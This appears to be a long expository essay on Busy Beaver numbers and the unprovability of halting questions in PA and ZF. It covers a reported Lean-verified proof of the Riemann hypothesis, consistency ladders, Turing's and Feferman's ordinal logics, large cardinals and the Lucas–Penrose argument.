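Lean's logic is stronger than ZF, so this doesn't quite establish that ZF can prove the machine runs forever. The volunteers who certified the proof used two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), both come with a formal proof, "relative to set theory", that they accept no false proof. This doesn't show which axioms a proof needs. Number theorists seldom need anything beyond ZF, so ZF very probably proves the hypothesis too, but someone would have to trace the axioms through the whole Lean proof to be sure.

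Few people had expected a proof of the hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A group of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. Before November, the record of failed attempts alone could not have shown whether the hypothesis was independent or merely hard. A long history of failure is therefore weak evidence of independence, and Antihydra's history goes back only to 2024.

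The proof also weakens an argument people sometimes make about Cryptids, that a statement may have no proof if it seems true only because numbers behave as if they were random. The Riemann hypothesis is about how closely the primes resemble random choices, and it has a proof.

The proof's length is at most weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the first proof of a theorem is rarely the shortest. Written out for people, the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* (Garud, 2026). If statements about small machines need proofs that long, people could mistake many provable statements for independent ones. But Williams mentions a rival draft of 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, which mathematicians were still checking in late November.

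One solved problem is weak evidence about the problems that are left. Mathematicians solve a problem of this kind by proving or refuting it, so any independent ones remain open. The list of solved problems would look the same whether independence was common or very rare among small machines.

### Small universal machines

A universal machine can imitate any machine described on its tape. The smallest known one with two symbols has 15 states and was published by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods in 2009. In the same year they described a six-state machine that is universal in a weaker sense, because its tape must start with a pattern that repeats forever on both sides.

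The 15-state universal machine can simulate the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory, so there is an input on which ZF cannot settle whether the 15-state machine halts. BB(15) concerns only runs on a blank tape, however, and here nearly all the complexity is in the input, so this result does not show that N_ZF is at most 15.

Adding states that print the input first would usually make the combined machine larger than the one it simulates. Each description of a 215-state machine needs its own printer, and there are about as many 215-state printers as descriptions. Most descriptions therefore need a printer with close to 215 states, in addition to the universal machine's 15. The method would help only if someone found a contradiction search with an unusually short description.

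Aaronson makes the same point about simple-looking problems in arithmetic and geometry, such as whether copies of a few given tiles can cover the plane. Some of these problems can encode any computation, but an instance independent of ZF typically has to contain a program that lists ZF's theorems.

Even a machine with very few states can pose a hard problem if it is given an input. Stérin and Woods mention one with three states and four symbols that applies the Collatz rule to any number written on its tape in base 3. On a blank tape, it has no interesting number to start from.

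Universal machines show that 15 states are enough for any computation. For ZF to be unable to settle whether a small machine halts on a blank tape, the machine would also have to generate complicated data for itself. Antihydra's sequence of odd and even values looks complicated enough, but nobody has found a way to make it carry out a chosen calculation.

### Whether PA and ZF fail at the same size

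N_PA cannot be larger than N_ZF, and Aaronson's 2020 conjectures put it at half the size. In 2025 he was less sure that the gap is large. He wrote that if small machines become complicated very suddenly, PA, ZFC and every other formal system might fail at almost the same number of states, perhaps seven.

Another argument for a small gap is that searches for contradictions in PA and in ZFC take similar numbers of states. Ligocki expects this for most theories, because the search and the rules of logic take up most of the machine and lists of axioms are about equally long. The records of November 2026, 192 states for PA and 215 for ZF, fit this. But Aaronson called it "weak evidence at best" for the thresholds themselves, and Ligocki pointed out that a theory may be unable to settle whether a machine halts even if the machine doesn't search through the theory's proofs. The number of states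 a search needs depends much more on the length of a theory's axioms than on their strength. Whether a small machine halts might instead depend on an arithmetic fact that ZF can prove and PA cannot, and then the gap could be large.

### Hard without being independent

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still doubt that unprovability in ZF begins anywhere near seven states. Long runs, encoded conjectures and universal machines show that small machines can do complicated things, but independence from ZF requires a machine to run forever without ZF being able to prove that it does. Every existing proof of a machine's independence relies on a deliberate connection between the machine and the consistency of some theory. Aaronson himself noted in 2025 that there are no natural examples of arithmetical statements unprovable in ZFC comparable to Goodstein's theorem for PA.

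People's impressions of small machines may also be biased, because they come from the machines that researchers have managed to explain. Ligocki compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Most of the explained machines follow tidy Collatz-like rules, but some of the six-state holdouts may behave quite differently. That could favour either side, because an unfamiliar machine might have an easy proof or none.

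The lack of any independence proof for a small machine supports the sceptic less than it may seem to. Proving that ZF cannot settle a machine usually requires showing that settling it would also prove Con(ZF) or something similar, and a small machine might be independent without any such connection. Elliot Glazer, who later built the 230-state machine, calls this a "black hole of mathematical justification", and in 2025 he conjectured that BB(7) is already one. If he is right, some seven-state machine runs forever, and the only evidence for this would be its failure to halt so far and probabilistic arguments that it never will. Aaronson told him that he will never be able to prove the conjecture if it is true.

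## What adding axioms can and cannot do

For every size n, some true axiom settles whether each n-state machine halts, but no single sound theory does this for all sizes. Both can hold because the axiom can change with n.

One such axiom is "BB(n) = L", where L is the true value of BB(n). Adding it to PA gives a theory that can settle whether any n-state machine halts by tracing the machine for L steps. For n = 6, this axiom would settle Antihydra and all the other holdouts. But the enlarged theory is still sound, and a program can still list its theorems, so there are larger machines whose halting it cannot settle.

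L is far too long to write out, even for n = 6. As Monroe (2026) notes in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, the axiom can instead name a machine b that runs for L steps, and assert that b halts and that no n-state machine halts later. This axiom is short, and simulating b until it halts and counting the steps gives the version that writes out L.

The difficulty is choosing b. Each n-state machine gives one candidate axiom, and PA can prove that at least one candidate is true, because any finite set of running times has a maximum. If PA could refute all the false candidates, it could therefore prove the value of BB(n). So when n is at least N_PA, PA fails to refute some false candidate. That candidate names a machine that runs forever, and adding the candidate to PA would give a consistent theory that wrongly proves the machine halts.

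Aaronson concludes that even if every value of BB(n) can be settled by some reasonable extension of ZF, there is no systematic way to find those extensions, because a program that found them could compute BB(n).

The needed information also cannot be much shorter than the description of b. If it were, an n-state machine could store it, compute BB(n) from it, and then run for more than BB(n) steps before halting, which no n-state machine can do.

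### Cunningham's observation

A Busy Beaver value also settles questions that seem to have nothing to do with small machines. Suppose that T is consistent and that an n-state machine searches it for a contradiction. Oscar Cunningham, a reader of Aaronson's blog, observed that PA with the true value of BB(n) then proves Con(T):

1. PA traces the search for L steps and finds that it has not halted.
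2. By the new axiom, no n-state machine halts after step L, so the search never halts.
3. PA proves that the search would halt if T were inconsistent, so T is consistent.

Therefore, if ZF is consistent, PA with the value of BB(215) added as an axiom proves Con(ZF). With the value of BB(493) added instead, PA proves the consistency of ZFC with subtle cardinals, provided that theory is consistent and the 493-state machine works as intended.

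PA + Con(ZF) proves every theorem of ZF that says a machine never halts, whatever the machine's size. Suppose ZF proves that M never halts. PA can check that proof. PA can also prove that if M did halt, ZF would prove that it halts, and so ZF would be inconsistent. Con(ZF) rules that out, so PA + Con(ZF) proves that M never halts.

Large-cardinal axioms assert that certain very large infinite sizes exist. Set theorists compare these axioms by asking which theories prove the consistency of which others. The Busy Beaver values give a sequence of theories, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for every consistent theory of the usual kind, some theory in the sequence proves that it is consistent. Cunningham, who called this sequence "a countable ladder", had assumed that the order of the axioms' strengths was too complicated for any such sequence to surpass them all.

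### Adding consistency statements one at a time

We can write down Con(ZF), unlike the true axiom for BB(215). Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* describes a chain of theories built by adding such consistency statements. The first theory, F₀, is ZF, and each later theory Fₙ₊₁ is Fₙ plus the statement that Fₙ is consistent. Let Cₙ be the machine that searches Fₙ for a contradiction.

| Theory | What it adds | What it newly settles | A machine it leaves unsettled |
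|---|---|---|---|
| F₀ | nothing (this is ZF) | | C₀ |
| F₁ | Con(F₀) | C₀ | C₁ |
| F₂ | Con(F₁) | C₁ | C₂ |
| F_ω | Con(F₀), Con(F₁), Con(F₂) and so on | all of C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on | C_ω |
| F_(ω+1) | Con(F_ω) | C_ω | C_(ω+1) |

The symbol ω stands for the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. The ordinals continue with ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, so the chain has no last theory.

If ZF is sound, so is F₁. Suppose F₁ proves that M halts. Then ZF proves that M or C₀ halts. This is a halting statement, because a single machine can run both and halt when either does. Since ZF is sound, the statement is true. C₀ never halts, so M does. The same argument works at each later step.

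However, a step along the chain need not raise the threshold. F₁ settles the 215-state machine, but the smallest machine that ZF cannot settle may have far fewer states and be unrelated to Con(ZF). In that case, F₁ might not settle it either.

### Turing's ordinal logics

Each theory in the chain leaves some machine unsettled. Turing studied whether, for every machine that runs forever, some theory in the chain proves that it does. This was part of his doctoral work at Princeton, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), published in 1939. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an "ordinal logic" as a uniform method of assigning a formal system to each representation of an ordinal.

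Turing proved that the answer is yes, and that stage ω + 1 is always far enough. His proof depends on which program lists the infinitely many axioms of F_ω, since different programs can produce the same list.

Let M be any machine that runs forever. In Aaronson's version of the proof, which assumes for simplicity that the starting theory F has finitely many axioms, a program P works as follows:

1. P lists the axioms of F.
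2. For t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, P checks whether M halts within t steps. If M does not, P lists Con(F_t). If M does, P lists Con(F_P), where F_P is the theory whose axioms P itself is listing.

P can refer to itself for the same reason that the machine D in an earlier section could. Since M never halts, P lists exactly the axioms of F_ω. The next theory in the chain adds Con(F_P), which lets it prove that M never halts. If M halted, F_P would include its own consistency as an axiom. By Gödel's second theorem, F_P would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the new axiom.

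### Why the theorem does not help

This proof does not depend on the consistency statements in F_ω. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that an unusual description of the starting theory is enough. Antihydra is a good example.

Suppose a program lists the axioms of PA while running Antihydra, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if Antihydra halts. Let PA* be the theory with these axioms. If Antihydra runs forever, PA* has the same axioms as PA. PA together with Con(PA*) proves that Antihydra never halts, because halting would make PA* inconsistent.

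This does not help solve the problem. A person who trusts PA has good reason to accept Con(PA), but has reason to accept Con(PA*) only after learning that Antihydra never halts. Similarly, using Turing's theorem requires knowing that P lists the axioms of F_ω, which is true only if M runs forever.

Turing wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". It showed that an ordinal logic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem if it was true, but only by assuming that it was true when choosing how to represent the ordinal. He had expected to use large ordinals with simple descriptions, but the proof used small ordinals with complicated descriptions.

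Turing had also hoped to classify theorems by "depth", according to how large an ordinal each one needs. For this to work, what a theory proves must depend only on the ordinal and not on how someone represents it. Turing called this property invariance and showed that it is incompatible with completeness.

An invariant ordinal logic proves nothing at infinite stages that it doesn't already prove at finite ones. To see why, suppose a statement B is provable at stage ω + 1, whichever representation we use, but not at any finite stage. For any machine M, we can write a representation that counts upwards while M runs and stops counting if M halts. Adding 1 at the end gives ω + 1 if M runs forever and a finite number if it halts. The corresponding theory proves B exactly when M runs forever. A program could then detect every machine that never halts by searching for proofs of B, which would solve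 the halting problem, and that is impossible.

### Feferman's stronger theorem

Turing's theorem covers every statement that a machine runs forever on a blank tape, but not statements such as "this program halts on every input", which is the form of Goodstein's theorem and the Collatz conjecture. Turing conjectured that a chain of stronger axioms would prove all the true statements of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that a slightly different chain does prove them all.

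Turing's axioms, known as local reflection, have the form "if T proves A, then A", with one axiom for each statement A. If T proves A, then T already proves the axiom. If it doesn't, the axiom follows from the true statement that a search for a proof of A never halts. The whole chain therefore proves only what follows from the starting theory together with all the true non-halting statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that some truths of the form "this program halts on every input" don't follow from these.

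Feferman used uniform reflection, the principle that for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n). PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem, and it also proves that every instance is provable in PA. Adding uniform reflection for PA therefore gives the general theorem in one step.

*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs and finds exactly how many steps are necessary. Any true statement that a program halts on every input can be proved in ω + 1 steps, but ω steps are not always enough. Pakhomov and colleagues regard the existence of such limits as a negative result. If a short chain with a contrived description can prove any statement of a given form, the chain's length doesn't measure how strong the statement is. The length does reflect a theory's strength when the ordinals have natural descriptions.

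Feferman's theorem has the same limitation as Turing's. Recognising that a representation is correct is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true.

One could try to avoid the catch by fixing the representations in advance along a "path", which chooses one compatible representation for every ordinal that a program can describe. Feferman showed that along some paths the theories prove every arithmetical truth. He and Clifford Spector then showed that along other paths the theories miss some true non-halting statements, even though those paths cover the same ordinals. The mathematician François Dorais explained to Aaronson that any path whose theories prove all true non-halting statements must be more complicated than the full set of representations, and identifying the members of that set is already much harder than solving the halting problem. *On the hierarchy of natural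 theories* (2021) says that the results therefore have limited "epistemic significance", as Feferman himself emphasised.

### Large-cardinal axioms

A single large-cardinal axiom can go further than many steps of the chain. Suppose we add to ZFC the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Some stage of von Neumann's hierarchy then satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. That stage contains all the natural numbers, so Con(ZFC) is also true there, and therefore ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent too. Repeating the argument proves the consistency of F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, and then of F_ω.

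A theory with stronger axioms can prove that weaker theories are consistent. The 493-state machine searches for a contradiction in a theory with subtle cardinals, which proves that all the theories mentioned earlier are consistent. None of those theories can prove that the machine runs forever, because it would then also prove its own consistency.

ZFC with a large-cardinal axiom is still one theory whose theorems a program can list, so it has its own threshold. Aaronson asked in an early draft of his survey whether, for every n, some large-cardinal axiom might settle BB(n), and no one knows the answer. If the answer is yes, no program can find the right axiom for each n. No one has shown that a large-cardinal axiom helps with a machine as small as Antihydra.

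### Reasons for believing a new axiom

The case for adding an axiom is strongest when the axiom is a consistency statement. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that anyone who accepts a list of axioms as true must also regard them as consistent, even though the axioms don't prove this. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that Con(F), the statement that F is consistent, must then be redundant. Aaronson replied that adding it makes new statements provable, although it doesn't make any new statements true. He conceded that the argument wouldn't persuade anyone who already doubts F.

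Large-cardinal axioms need other support, because a person can accept ZFC without accepting them. Gödel suggested two kinds of reason in 1947. Intrinsic reasons come from the idea of a set. For example, if the hierarchy of sets goes on as far as possible, it seems arbitrary to stop it before the first inaccessible cardinal. Extrinsic reasons come from an axiom's consequences, such as shorter proofs of known theorems or solutions to old problems, much as physicists judge a hypothesis by what it explains.

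Someone who doubts that large cardinals, such as subtle cardinals, exist can still rely on large cardinal axioms to settle halting problems, as long as the resulting theory is consistent. As an earlier section showed, if a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves that a machine runs forever, the machine does run forever. Part of the evidence for consistency is that set theorists have worked with these axioms for decades without finding a contradiction. This is weaker than a proof, since the shortest derivation of a contradiction could be too long for anyone to have found.

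An axiom stating a Busy Beaver value has neither kind of support. The idea of a Turing machine doesn't indicate which 215-state machine runs longest before halting, and nobody could derive useful consequences from the axiom without first knowing which machine to name.

### Busy Beaver values in complexity theory

Monroe also uses Busy Beaver values as axioms, but to study how long proofs have to be. Tautologies are formulas, such as "p or not p", that are true whatever their variables stand for. A propositional proof system is any method of proving tautologies whose proofs a program can check quickly. Such a system is optimal if, compared with any other system, the length of its shortest proofs is at most a fixed power, such as the square or cube, of the length of the other system's. Whether an optimal system exists is an open question, though most researchers believe that none does.

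Monroe relates this to the statement "U has no proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols", for a theory U. If U is consistent, another theory S can always prove this statement by checking every string of up to m symbols, but the length of that proof grows exponentially with m. S "simulates" U if it also has proofs of these statements whose length is at most some fixed power of m.

Let B_n be a weak theory of arithmetic together with the true value of BB(n). Monroe proves that no optimal proof system exists if and only if every sound theory S of a suitable kind fails to simulate B_n for all large enough n.

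The proof uses the idea behind Cunningham's observation. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák had shown in 1989 that if no optimal system exists, then for every S there is some consistent theory T that S does not simulate. For large enough n, B_n proves Con(T). S therefore cannot simulate B_n, because it would then also have short proofs about T, which it lacks. Conversely, an optimal system would give a sound theory that simulates every consistent theory of this kind, including all the B_n. The Busy Beaver values give one sequence that works for every S, whereas the earlier result needed a possibly different T for each S.

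Monroe also proves that, whatever the answer to the open question, a fixed sound theory can prove for only finitely many n that S simulates weak arithmetic with the value of BB(n). If it could do so for arbitrarily large n, a program could extract upper bounds on BB(n) from its theorems and use them to solve the halting problem. The short proofs might therefore exist without any particular theory being able to prove that they do.

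The equivalence restates the question about optimal systems without answering it. Monroe suggests that some open problems in complexity theory may need a new axiom about what information a theory can use in short proofs. Such an axiom would need extrinsic justification, for example by connecting results that had seemed separate or by having consequences it wasn't designed to have. Monroe has no proof that any of these problems is independent of ZFC.

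### Gödel and absolutely unsolvable problems

If a machine runs forever, adding some true axiom to the proof system makes this provable. The axiom could simply be "this machine runs forever". This doesn't settle whether people could always come to recognise a suitable axiom as true.

According to Bagaria, David Hilbert seemed to believe that a formal system for all ordinary mathematics could be complete, consistent and decidable. Gödel's theorems ruled this out, but Gödel kept part of Hilbert's optimism by no longer requiring a single system. Kennedy (2021) traces Gödel's program for large cardinals to a lecture he gave at Princeton in 1946. Turing had defined computability without tying it to any one formalism, and Gödel wanted to do the same for provability. He thought that stronger and stronger axioms of infinity might together decide every question of set theory.

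In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve by any proof they could come to accept, or both. If the mind is as limited as some program, then a program could list every true statement people can ever establish, and any such list omits the fact that some particular machine runs forever. Gödel believed that the mind does surpass machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't claim to have proved this.

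The Busy Beaver results are consistent with his view, because mathematicians might always find the next axiom by some insight that no program captures. But the results don't support it strongly, since the proofs of the five known Busy Beaver values needed no new axiom.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, claimed to prove what Gödel only believed, that no program can match a human mathematician. Suppose that a program F produces exactly the statements that some mathematician can prove. They argued that the mathematician can see that C_F, the machine that searches F for a contradiction, never halts. F cannot prove this, so the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, and the same argument applies to every F.

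Hilary Putnam had already published the main objection in 1960. The mathematician can prove that *if* F is consistent, C_F never halts, but F can prove that too. To conclude that C_F never halts, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. People have good reasons to believe this of PA, whose axioms they understand. But a program that captured everything a person could ever prove would probably be far too complicated for that person to understand, and the person might not know which program it was. People also sometimes accept inconsistent axioms. Gottlob Frege built his theory of arithmetic on axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

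Lucas answered that people give up a belief when they find that it leads to a contradiction, so their mistakes are not part of what they really hold. But the argument needs people to know that no errors remain, and correcting the errors they have found doesn't give them that knowledge. In 1994 Penrose offered a version in which mathematicians know that their most secure methods are sound. David Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, even if people are not machines, so the contradiction doesn't show that they aren't machines.

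Adding consistency statements does not require a human, either. A program can add Con(F), then Con(F₁), and continue through every ordinal for which it has a representation. To go further, it needs a representation that its programmer did not provide for. Turing attributed such steps to "intuition", by which he meant spontaneous judgements that don't result from conscious reasoning. He wrote that these are often but not always correct. The Lucas–Penrose argument works only if people have an intuition that never fails and know that it never fails.

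### Doubts about definite answers

Gödel, Lucas and Penrose all assumed that each machine either halts or doesn't, whether or not anyone can prove which. Mathematical pluralists doubt that every mathematical question has a single answer. Many limit this doubt to questions about sets. Feferman, for example, thought that the continuum hypothesis was not a definite problem, but that questions about the whole numbers were. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins goes further, arguing that there are many universes of sets, none privileged over the others, and that the whole numbers of one may look nonstandard from another.

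Pluralists take the more radical view that looking for the true axiom is a mistake. If ZF is sound, adding Con(ZF) and adding its negation both give consistent theories, and the second theory has models in which the search for a contradiction in ZF halts after a nonstandard number of steps. A pluralist can study the two theories as different subjects, as geometers do with Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

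One reply is to specify the ordinary numbers exactly with second-order logic, in which induction applies to every set of numbers, not just those a formula can describe. This rules out nonstandard numbers. But as the online essay *Second-Order Logic* explains, no effective method derives all the consequences of second-order axioms, so they don't provide a usable proof system. A pluralist can also object that the meaning of "every set of numbers" may also vary between universes.

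In his survey, Aaronson replies that everyone agrees that BB(2) = 6 and BB(3) = 21, whatever axioms they prefer, so if BB(1000) has no definite value, there should be some n at which the values stop being definite. He asks which n that is. The threshold N_ZF depends on the choice of ZF, and a stronger theory may have a higher threshold, so N_ZF is not an obvious answer. A pluralist could answer that "definite", like "heap", has no exact boundary. That is harder to accept here than for heaps, because every machine follows equally precise rules, however many states it has.

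### Any computable prover

The limits on proof systems also apply to programs that search for proofs, including programs that add axioms as they run. Suppose a program never outputs a false statement about halting. A program can list all of its statements, so there is at least one machine that runs forever but that it never identifies as doing so. Changing the axioms during the run doesn't remove this limit, because the rule for changing them is part of the program.

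*At the Limits of Computability* likewise concludes that however sophisticated AI systems become, the Busy Beaver problem will still include questions "beyond the reach of any given algorithm". This applies to each algorithm separately, so it doesn't identify a machine that every AI system must fail on. It also gives no reason to think that people could settle the machines that a particular system cannot.

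A prover that accepts only proofs checked in Lean can show that the 215-state machine runs forever, because Lean can prove Con(ZF). But anything Lean can prove about whether a machine halts can also be proved in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, and the theory with subtle cardinals proves that this weaker theory is consistent. If the theory with subtle cardinals is itself consistent and the 493-state machine works as intended, the machine runs forever, and no prover can show this in Lean without adding an axiom.
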